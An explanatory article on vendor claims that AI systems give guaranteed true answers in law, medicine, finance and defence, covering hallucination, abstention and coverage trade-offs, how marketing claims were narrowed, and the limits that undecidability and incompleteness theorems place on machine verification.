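# Claims that AI can guarantee true answers in law, medicine, finance and defence, and the limits of verifying them

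## What would it mean for an AI system to guarantee a true answer?

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work in law, medicine, finance and defence promise that their systems cannot give a wrong answer. Such a system usually contains a large language model, a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. A common mistake these models make is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. A guarantee against mistakes is a claim that, under stated assumptions, errors of a stated kind cannot occur or occur no more often than a stated rate.

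Law, medicine, finance and defence are high-liability domains, meaning that errors are damaging and sometimes irreversible, and a court, a regulator or a client can hold someone responsible for them. Because of these consequences, people need a guarantee about a drug dose that they don't need about a restaurant recommendation, even if models err equally often on both.

### How a language model produces an answer

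A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, a short string of characters that is often part of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit the patterns in a huge collection of text. During post-training, they adjust the numbers again to make the responses more useful and remove some of the errors. The basic procedure for generating an answer has no step that checks a statement against the world. Developers can add one by connecting the model to a search engine, a database or a calculator, and the answer's reliability then depends on that tool and on how the model uses the results.

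Training text can teach a language model to write grammatical sentences without teaching it the facts to put in them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling with birthdays. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a date that appeared once or never in that text, but it can still write a flawless sentence containing a date. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It returned three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

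LawZero's *Your AI sounds confident but that doesn't mean it's right* describes how readers see the same calm, polished tone whether the content is real or invented. LawZero, which is developing its own AI system, also claims that a model cannot distinguish its real answers from the ones it makes up. That is probably too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) carry information about whether the answer is right. Readers cannot see that information in the answer itself.

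### True, correct to specification, grounded

A statement is true if it matches the world. An output is correct to specification if it satisfies a written set of rules, whether or not those rules match the world. An answer is grounded if the documents supplied to the system support it. Sellers can mistake one of these properties for another without noticing, because in easy cases an answer has all three.

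An answer can be true, correct to specification or grounded in a document without being the other two. Suppose a tenant asks how many days she has to appeal against an eviction, and the law gives her 21. The system's rules set the limit at 14 days because the programmers wrote them before the law changed. The only document she uploads is a letter in which her landlord mistakenly puts the limit at 28. The answer "21 days" is true, but it breaks the system's rules and no document supports it. The answer "14 days" is correct to specification, but it is false and ungrounded, and a tenant who reads it on day 16 will give up an appeal that she could still bring. The answer "28 days" is grounded in the letter, but it is false and breaks the rules, and if she relies on it she may file a week late.

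*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws much the same line, separating factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied text or the user's instructions. LawZero recounts an experiment that resembles the example of the landlord's letter. A team at Mount Sinai planted one invented condition or laboratory test in each of a set of otherwise normal patient descriptions, and the models built on the false detail about two thirds of the time. In one sense the models did as asked, since they worked from the text they were given.

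A checker is a program or person that inspects an answer before it goes out. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it accepts every right one, where "right" and "wrong" are judged by the standard the checker applies. A checker that is sound and complete by the outdated rules would accept "14 days" and reject the correct answer.

### Three senses of "infallible"

A seller who calls a system infallible might mean that it has made no errors so far, that its error rate is below some limit, or that it cannot make errors.

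A record of no failures is the weakest of these claims, and how weak depends on the record's length. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran their method for limiting a model's errors 500 times on resampled data. In their best cases, no run exceeded the permitted error rate. They point out that this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. If each run had a 0.6% chance of failing, the chance of 500 runs without a failure would be 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5%, which is too high to rule out that failure rate.

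A claim about a system's error rate is more informative than a claim about its past record, and it openly allows for errors. A system that gets one answer in a thousand wrong will give about a thousand wrong answers to a million questions. Only the claim that a system cannot err is a claim of strict infallibility, and a longer record or a lower error rate never amounts to that.

Philosophers have long argued about whether human knowledge needs to be infallible in that strict sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Fallibilism* defines fallibilism as the thesis that no belief can have conclusive rational support. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept some version of the thesis, and most of them also hold that people know a great deal. On their view, a person can know that it is raining even though her evidence leaves some room for error. The article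 adds that "fallible" does not mean "false", so a critic who shows that an AI system could be wrong has not yet shown that any of its answers is wrong.

Infallibilists reply that this weakens the word "know". *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) argues that it sounds contradictory to say someone knows a thing but has not eliminated every possibility of error. Yet if knowledge requires infallibility, we seem to know next to nothing. Lewis describes this predicament as being caught between "the rock of fallibilism and the whirlpool of scepticism". He proposes that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. The main limit on what we may ignore is that we may never properly ignore the possibility that is actually the case.

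A guarantee with stated assumptions is similar, in that it excludes every error except those that would arise if an assumption were false. If the system's maker assumes that the rules are up to date and they are not, the guarantee does not protect the tenant, even if the maker sincerely believed they were. The difference is that the maker can write the assumptions down for a buyer to inspect.

Lewis also uses a lottery to separate high probability from knowledge. You hold one ticket in a fair lottery and believe that you will lose. The more losing tickets there are, the better supported your belief is, but Lewis thinks no number of them makes it knowledge, because you might still win. A fallibilist can reject his general conclusion about justification, but it is hard to deny that claiming a 99.9% success rate is different in kind from guaranteeing that a particular answer cannot be wrong.

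An AI system is unlikely to be able to guarantee a true answer in the strict sense for claims that rest on experience. Norton's *Inductive Fallibilism* argues that we may well believe a true claim about the world, but our only means of finding out whether it is true is fallible, so we cannot be certain. A fallibilist can also question how we come to believe mathematical truths, even those such as 2 + 2 = 4 that could not have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people make mistakes when they construct proofs, and that a method that sometimes yields false beliefs gives only fallible support to the true ones. A machine that checks proofs removes some of those mistakes, but relying on it requires assumptions about the machine.

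### Why a guarantee has to state its coverage

A system that responds "I don't know" to every question never gives a wrong answer, so it would satisfy a promise of only "no wrong answers" despite being useless. To abstain is to decline to answer or to return "cannot verify". Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, so a system that always abstains has a coverage of zero.

Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly better version, which joins a stored list of questions and answers to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it returns "I don't know" for everything else. If the list is right and the calculator works, this system is guaranteed not to hallucinate, but it can answer very few of the questions a lawyer or a doctor would want to ask.

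The theory of trading coverage for accuracy predates today's language models. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes this trade-off for programs that sort cases into categories and may refuse a case. In the usual notation, a function *f* produces an answer, and a function *g* equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that *g* = 1, and risk is the average error among the cases where *g* = 1. Risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because it has no answers to average over.

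*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarises a result from the 2010 work that rests on two strong assumptions: the data contain no mistakes, and the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates. Under these assumptions, a program can answer without error while its coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate. It does this by answering only when every candidate rule that fits the examples gives the same answer. Suppose that a pension starts at some whole-number age, the same for everybody, and that the program has seen a claimant of 60 refused and one of 70 accepted. It can then answer with certainty for anyone aged 60 or under and anyone aged 70 or over, and it abstains in between. More examples narrow the gap. But if a clerk misrecorded one case, or if the pension also depends on years of work, the guarantee does not hold.

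Real systems have no such list of candidates, so they lose something in the trade, and a single figure can hide the loss. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of factual recall that lets models decline to answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a small model, MiniCPM5-2B, had a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%. The model attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of all the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was −12, so it must have got about 20% wrong, or roughly seven in ten of the answers it gave. The test calculates the 78% by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined, and subtracting the result from 100%. A buyer who read the figure as the share of the model's answers that were right would be badly misled.

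Much larger models do better, but their ranking also depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures coverage and risk separately and compares systems by their risk at the same coverage.

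Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a system should be before it answers, as a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Most existing tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for much of the guessing that remains after post-training. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer sets the threshold at 50%, which would reward a doctor for giving a diagnosis only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a standard few patients would accept.

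### Each answer, or the average over many

A guarantee with stated coverage may still apply to each answer or only to the average. A per-answer guarantee means that every answer the system releases is right if the assumptions hold. An average guarantee means that no more than, say, 5% of the released answers are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

The two can seem alike to a buyer but be very different for the person who asked. If a system answers 900 routine questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 1% of the routine questions and 30% of the hard ones wrong, it makes 9 + 30 = 39 errors, or 3.9%. That is within the promised 5%, but someone with a hard question still faces a 30% chance of a wrong answer. An insurer with thousands of claims can plan around the average, but a claimant with only one claim can't.

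A model's average error also depends on the mix of questions. Salem and colleagues tested a standard method for keeping that average under a limit. When they changed the proportions of different groups of questions, the error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their own method sets a separate threshold for each group and abstains more often. On a multiple-choice science test, it kept within the limit in every trial for two of the three models, but coverage, the share of questions answered, fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the same two models either abstained entirely or still exceeded the limit for some group. Even a guarantee for each group covers only the average error within that group, not each answer.

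### Where the answer to one tax question can fail

A woman sells her flat at a profit and asks an AI tax assistant whether she owes tax on the gain. Suppose the law exempts the gain, up to a limit, if the seller lived in the home for at least 24 of the 60 months before the sale.

The user supplies the facts, and they may be wrong. For example, she might say she lived in a flat for two years, forgetting the four months when she rented it out and stayed with her sister. The system's internal checks won't reveal those months unless it prompts her about them.

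The system then has to choose the rule that applies. In January, Parliament may have changed the number of months, or a different provision may govern sellers who ran a business from one of the rooms. A system that applies last year's rule without error can still give the wrong answer for a sale made this year.

The inference is the step from the facts and the rule to the result. A program might get this step wrong by reading "at least 24" as "more than 24". Proof helps most here, but proving that a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't show that the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. His inference is valid, but his premise gives him no good reason to believe the conclusion.

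Finally, the system has to put the result into a sentence, which can introduce an error even when the calculation is right. Suppose the calculation returns "exempt up to the ceiling; the seller must still report the sale". A language model might turn this into "You don't need to do anything about tax on this sale." The seller then doesn't report the sale and receives a penalty.

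## What have companies claimed, and what did the claims cover?

Since 2023, companies have advertised AI systems that do not make up facts, cite only real cases, prove their answers or cannot hallucinate. Most of these promises cover less than a buyer might assume. A seller can make a broad claim defensible by limiting what it applies to, limiting what the system can output, promising that answers follow a set of rules rather than that they are true, or stating an error rate instead of promising no errors. Each of these weakens the promise, but the weaker promise can still be worth paying for.

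### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Casetext, a US legal technology company, made one of the broadest early claims in 2023, when it wrote that CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers, "does not make up facts". Casetext said this was because it had restricted CoCounsel to answering from reliable sources, such as the company's own database of case law and statutes, or not answering at all. CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. In an article on JD Supra, Casetext argued that lawyers could not trust such a model alone but could trust a product that combined it with safeguards.

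Those restrictions would not support the claim even if they worked perfectly, because a system that reads only genuine judgments can still misstate one or rely on one that a later court overruled. Casetext's statement also gave no coverage figure, so a buyer couldn't tell how often CoCounsel would decline to answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested several legal research tools and found that they hallucinated. It quotes Casetext's statement and notes that neither Casetext nor its competitors had provided clear evidence for their claims.

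LexisNexis, a large legal publisher, worded its claim more carefully. When it released its research assistant Lexis+ AI to US customers in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, as LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) reported. The promise applied only to citations with a link to the source document. In a blog post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, LexisNexis vice president Serena Wellen wrote that "our promise is not perfection", that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate, and that users should check any citation without a link. Her post describes five steps the system takes with each question and gives figures for its speed and the hours it saves, but not for how many citations LexisNexis had tested or how many were wrong.

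A promise that citations are real does not cover the sentences they are meant to support. A tool could falsely say that a landlord may change the locks once the rent is ten days late, and link to a real judgment that held the opposite. The law firm Steptoe points out in *The Weekly Inference* that a link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence, is still good law or fits the facts of the case. The promise is still useful because lawyers have filed briefs that cite invented cases. A link that opens the real judgment would prevent that mistake and make the others easier to catch.

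LexisNexis later weakened even this promise. It retitled the same post *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), removed the opening paragraph, and now calls the linked citations "verified and reliable" instead of "hallucination-free". In the British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, the company promises only that all results have linked citations, not that the citations are right. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to vet every linked citation before using it in a court filing or in advice to a client.

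The revisions came too late for at least one buyer. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a survey of current and archived marketing pages, describes a US lawyer who quoted the post's original opening paragraph to a court to explain why the plaintiff's side had relied on Lexis+ AI. The lawyer was later fined $3,500.

LLRX reports that the startup UnlikelyAI also softened its claim. In mid-2025, the company opened its home page with the claim to be hallucination-free. It later dropped the phrase, but still implies that combining a neural network with explicit logic keeps its system from hallucinating. LLRX cites no test supporting either claim.

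The survey's author concluded that the main companies had been more cautious than expected and had not all promised zero hallucinations. Harvey, one of the earliest companies to sell AI to law firms, apparently never made that promise. It said only that it had reduced its hallucination rate, and it published a benchmark on hallucinations in October 2024. However, the survey covers written marketing, and its author suspects that salespeople and trainers were more optimistic in person.

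### A rate in place of zero

Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in August 2023, also moved from a denial to an accuracy figure. In an interview for Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said its AI-Assisted Research tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests. This is a more honest claim than "does not make up facts", because someone can check it and a law firm can weigh it against the cost of reviewing every answer. Unlike the denial, though, it gives no assurance about any particular answer, so lawyers still have to check each one.

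Thomson Reuters' *Inside CoCounsel Legal* also uses a vaguer qualification, describing a team that works to keep the product's output "free of harmful hallucinations". The word "harmful" allows for harmless errors, but whether an error is harmful depends on how the lawyer uses the output. A wrong filing date may not matter much in a background memo but could ruin an appeal.

A success rate is most useful when the seller publishes the count behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a test in which models wrote financial reports and an automatic checker examined every number and citation. A report failed if it contained any invented item. According to Exame's *Por que a IA mente?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 16 of 18 attempts and earlier models passed none. Because Anthropic gave the count, readers can estimate how uncertain the result is. If the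 attempts were a fair sample, two failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate between about 1% and 35%.

### Agreement with supplied rules

In December 2024 Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, announced a preview of Automated Reasoning checks, a product that uses formal logic to compare a model's response with a written policy. The announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), offered "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, but its next lines narrowed this to proof that the response complies with a policy that experts have written.

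This limit matters less when the buyer makes the rules. AWS gives the example of a company that checks answers about its own human resources policy. The company decides how much leave its staff receive, so agreement with an up-to-date policy is nearly the same as truth, and the company can update the encoded policy itself. A hospital that encodes a treatment guideline gets less assurance, because the guideline doesn't determine how patients respond to treatment, and an answer can agree with it and still be wrong.

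AWS announced the product's general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promising "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a method that is right up to 99% of the time does not provide proof in the usual sense. "Up to" also describes the best result, so the figure is not an error bound, which would have to cover the worst result.

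It is also unclear what the 99% measures. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A checker that recognises 99% of the right answers will accept 891 of them, but it could accept any number of the wrong ones, from none to all 100. The buyer of a safety check mostly cares about how many wrong answers it accepts. The announcement includes neither that number nor a description of the test.

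Pramaana Labs, a startup founded in 2025, wants to apply the same idea to rules that its customers did not write. In a June 2026 press release, the company promised to take AI "from probably right to provably right" in tax, law, healthcare, finance and government (Pramaana Labs, 2026). Its system translates a user's question into a formal statement, tries to prove the answer from an encoded version of the field's rules, and returns either a proof or the rule that the answer breaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), the underlying tool is Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check.

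BoldCap's *The Hardest Problems Aren't Unsolvable. They're Unformalized*, written by one of Pramaana's investors, calls this a "one-sided guarantee", meaning that the system is provably right when it answers and silent when it cannot prove an answer. This claims that the checker is sound, but not that it is complete. The offer is sensible, since a tax adviser is better off with no answer than with a confident wrong one. But its value depends on what share of questions the system can answer, and Pramaana's press release doesn't give that figure.

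The release's one piece of evidence is that the system "has never produced a confidently wrong verified answer". It does not state how many answers the system has given, on what questions, or who judged them. If the system had given 50 answers, a perfect record would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. If Pramaana's staff encoded a tax rule wrongly, the system could prove a false answer from it, and checking the answer against the same encoded rule would not expose the mistake. The Next Web's *Pramaana Labs raised $27M to wrap AI in mathematical proof* (2026) notes that Pramaana still has to encode the rules one field at a time, and concludes that "the work is still ahead of the product".

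Two later announcements made claims closer to what a proof can establish. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. Such a proof can rule out a specified kind of flaw, which is valuable even if the library has other faults.

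In November, Luminance, which sells contract analysis software, released a test version of a tool that translates contract provisions into formal rules and looks for conflicts between them. Luminance tried it on the provisions for board appointments, voting and amendments in the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The filing reserves four of seven board seats for directors elected by a trust, but the tool showed that the trust cannot fill one of the four without the agreement of a committee or, in some circumstances, of employees. Luminance promises to show how provisions interact and to let people inspect the reasoning, which is much less than promising true legal answers. The results still depend on translating the provisions accurately.

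### Limited outputs

Scaled Cognition, a California company that sells AI for customer service, announced a $100 million investment in June 2026. Its press release, Scaled Cognition (2026), describes its model, APT, as "eliminating hallucinations and guaranteeing policy-adherent performance". Vinod Khosla, whose firm led this investment and Pramaana's, went further and called APT "a model that will not give you a wrong answer".

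The company's chief executive, Dan Roth, was more modest in an interview for the Wall Street Journal article *Scaled Cognition Proposes a More ‘Reliable’ Approach to AI* (Rosenbush, 2026). He said that APT predicts structured objects, such as programs and database queries, as well as text. He explained that this works because the company's customers need answers in narrow domains, and that the techniques "don't really work" when applied to everything. Roth gave the example of a prescription refill, where one wrong digit in the prescription number could send a patient the wrong medicine. A system that fetches the number with a database query doesn't have to generate the digits itself, which removes one source of error, though it could still fetch the number of a different prescription.

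As evidence, Scaled Cognition named a large customer, Genesys, which is also an investor, and said it had others among the 500 largest US companies. It published no error rate or test with the announcement. It expected its customers to automate more than a billion service interactions within a year. At that volume, even one error per 100,000 interactions would mean 10,000 wrong answers. The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* says that if APT merely reduces errors, it will join many earlier tools "that promised reliability and delivered improvement".

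TypeSafe AI limits outputs much further. Its model Jev, released on 15 September 2026, writes no text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), it returns a choice from a list of named options, a score on a scale, a probability that a statement is true or, in a later version, the position of an object in an image. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* attributes this to the design, in which Jev picks from at most 255 options instead of composing sentences.

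A model that makes no statements can still be wrong, even if it cannot hallucinate in the sense of producing a fluent false statement. Suppose a customer writes, "I don't want my money back, I want the replacement you promised me", and the options are "refund", "replacement" and "complaint". Jev's design ensures that it will return one of the three, but not that it will return "replacement". If it picks "refund" and another program inserts the label into a standard email, the customer will read a fluent false statement about what she asked for. If she wanted something not on the list, every label would be wrong.

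TypeSafe's technical aims allow for such mistakes. It trains Jev so that when Jev gives an answer a probability of 80%, that answer is right about 80% of the time and wrong about 20% of the time. A business can then act on the high-probability answers and send the others to a person.

TypeSafe has published one case study, from a recruitment firm that uses Jev to cut 6,000 candidates for each job to a shortlist of 2,000. In a comparison across 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the firm had been using, kept 93.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the cost fell by 88%. TypeSafe had published neither a research paper nor the model by the time of a large investment in October, and Inc. Russia reported that nobody had independently checked Jev when it launched.

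A system that returns only fixed labels also doesn't explain its answers. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, accepts that a language model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of how it reached an answer, but argues that outsiders have no other record to inspect. Losing that record may be acceptable when software sorts suspected fraud for later review, but it is harder to accept when the law entitles someone to know why a system decided against her.

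In return, fixed outputs let a programmer plan for every one of them. In TypeSafe's customer service example, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether she is eligible and applies the refund limit. Jev may misclassify her email, but if the code is right, that error can't cause a payment above the limit.

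## Which questions can a machine settle with certainty?

Code that checks a refund against a fixed limit always finishes, and its answer is correct if the code is correct. But in the 1930s, mathematicians proved that for certain kinds of question, no program can answer them all. These proofs don't show that AI systems must make mistakes, although some researchers now cite them as evidence for that. Claims that professionals disagree about are usually hard to prove for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing record or a vague word.

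### Decidable, semi-decidable and undecidable

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single procedure halts with the right answer for every question in the class. Questions of the form "Is this whole number even?" are decidable because a program only has to check the last digit. A class is semi-decidable if a single procedure halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. A class is undecidable if no procedure halts with the right answer for every question in it. Some undecidable classes are still semi-decidable.

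The best-known of these is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. You can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. But if it is still running after a year, you can't tell whether it will ever stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that a semi-decidable class becomes decidable if a second procedure can confirm the "no" answers. You run the two procedures side by side, and one of them eventually finishes. The halting problem lacks a general procedure for confirming that a program will never stop.

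### Turing's diagonal argument

The mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, showed that no such method exists. The modern version of his argument assumes that someone has written a perfect halting checker and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program and any input, and always correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. It takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out what P would do if P received its own text as input.
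3. If H returns "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H returns "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H returns "runs forever", D stops.

H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The argument is called diagonal because it can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell records whether that row's program stops on that column's text, so the diagonal cells record whether each program stops on its own text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell records. D therefore differs from every program in the table, although the table was supposed to include all programs.

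Turing's own version concerned machines that print digits forever, which he called "circle-free". He supposed that a tester could identify them and designed a machine that uses it to check the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, some of which describe machines. Whenever the tester approves one, Turing's machine calculates and prints a digit of that machine's output. Eventually it reaches the number that describes itself. The tester cannot correctly reject that number, because Turing's machine would go on printing digits forever. But if the tester approves it, the machine has to copy a digit of its own output that it has not yet produced, so it gets stuck. Turing preferred this proof to a shorter one that he feared might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

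### Rice's theorem and the checking of programs

A software buyer usually wants to know more than whether a program stops. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (H. G. Rice, 1953) extends Turing's result to almost anything else the buyer might ask about what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If at least one program has a property of this kind and at least one lacks it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

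*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) proves this by showing that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program returns the right tax for every input, and you have one program that does return the right tax. You want to know whether another program, Q, halts on a certain input. You write a third program that runs Q on that input, ignores the result, and then runs the correct tax program. This third program returns the right tax if Q halts, and returns nothing if Q runs forever. Checking the third program would therefore tell you whether Q halts, which no program can determine for every Q.

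The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also does not cover questions such as whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, which a checker can settle by running the program for that many steps.

Because of Rice's theorem, no checker of program behaviour can be sound and complete and also return an answer for every program. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains that tools which inspect code without running it will in general either raise false alarms or miss real errors, and that missing errors is worse in mission-critical software. Other tools need human help. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes provers that require the user to write an invariant for each loop whose number of repetitions is not fixed in advance. An invariant is a statement that stays true on every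 pass through the loop, and non-experts find invariants hard to write.

Some designers weaken soundness itself. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a compromise called "soundiness", in which a tool is sound apart from exceptions that experts know about and consider inevitable. This may be reasonable among experts, but a hospital or a bank that buys the tool may not know the exceptions.

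*Software is infrastructure* also points out that engineers usually analyse programs in specific contexts, where the general limits may not matter. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove properties of a particular one, as Anthropic reported doing for 123 software libraries.

### What Gödel and Tarski proved

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether any text is a proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

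According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. This form of the theorem includes an improvement J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. The arithmetic required is no more than Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms about zero, counting up by one, addition and multiplication.

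Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that statements about numbers could describe what the system can prove. He then constructed a statement G that the system proves equivalent to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. Gödel had to assume more than consistency to show that the system cannot disprove G either. Rosser constructed a different statement for which consistency is enough to show both.

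Another system can prove G, if only by adding G as an axiom, but it will then have an unprovable statement of its own. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, although people often read it that way. Logicians also call G "undecidable", meaning that one particular system can neither prove nor disprove it. This causes confusion because the halting problem is undecidable in a different sense, which is that no single procedure can answer every question in a whole class.

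Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. The language contains no formula "True" for which the system proves, for every statement A in that language, that A is True if and only if A. If there were such a formula, one could construct a statement L that the system proves equivalent to "L is not True", which would make the system inconsistent. A richer language can define truth for the first one, but not for itself.

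Under a closely related form of the theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Since arithmetic can describe any set of statements that a program can list, no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods. A universal truth machine is therefore impossible even for statements about whole numbers. The theorem does not prevent a machine from checking a particular fact, such as whether a landlord's letter gives the right date.

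### Some classes from either side of the line

Many useful classes of questions are decidable. The first three in this table are, and the last two are only semi-decidable.

| Class of questions | Example | Can one procedure settle them all? | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic: statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Can these eligibility conditions all hold at once? | Yes | Exponential for every known method |
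| Linear integer arithmetic: whole numbers with addition, but without multiplying one unknown by another | Can a pharmacy supply exactly 43 tablets in packs of 6, 9 and 20? | Yes | At least doubly exponential for any method |
| Polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers | Does *x*² + *y*² = 3 have a solution? | Yes | Doubly exponential in the number of variables for the standard method |
| First-order validity: statements with "every" and "some" | Does this conclusion follow from these premises, whatever the terms refer to? | Only when the answer is yes | No limit that a program could calculate in advance |
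| Polynomial equations over the integers | Does *x*² + *y*² = 3 have a whole-number solution? | Only when the answer is yes | No limit that a program could calculate in advance |

When a procedure takes exponential time, each addition to the question multiplies the running time by a roughly fixed factor. Doubly exponential time grows much faster, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition alone is decidable, and Tarski published a decision method for the real numbers in 1948. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to either system. Tarski's system includes multiplication, but its formulas cannot define the set of whole numbers, as Gödel's proof requires.

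First-order validity is semi-decidable because a machine can list every possible proof, shortest first, and stop when it finds one that ends in the conclusion being tested. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the machine may search forever. In 1936, Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved that no method can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows.

For equations over the integers, a machine can try whole numbers in turn until it finds a solution, but it may never show that there isn't one. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, completed the proof that no general method can decide whether such an equation has a solution. The equation in the table, however, is easy to settle. It has no whole-number solution because the only squares no larger than 3 are 0 and 1, and no two of them add up to 3.

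### Decidable questions that take too long

A decidable question can still be impossible to settle in practice. With 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, can often handle far more than 300 facts by ruling out huge groups of combinations at once. But nobody can promise that it will finish the next problem in time, so commercial products set a time limit and need a response for when it runs out.

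The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives checking whether two numbers share a factor as an example of an easy problem. Euclid's method solves it, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the smaller number. For two 100-digit numbers, it needs no more than about 500 divisions.

Even the halting problem is decidable for a computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input. Such a machine has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. But one megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 million possible states, so waiting for the machine to stop or repeat a state could take too long to be practical.

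### A class of questions is not a single question

An undecidability theorem does not imply that a particular answer is beyond proof, though people often infer that it does. Consider a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could determine whether it would ever stop. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, so we now know that it never will, even though the halting problem remains undecidable in general.

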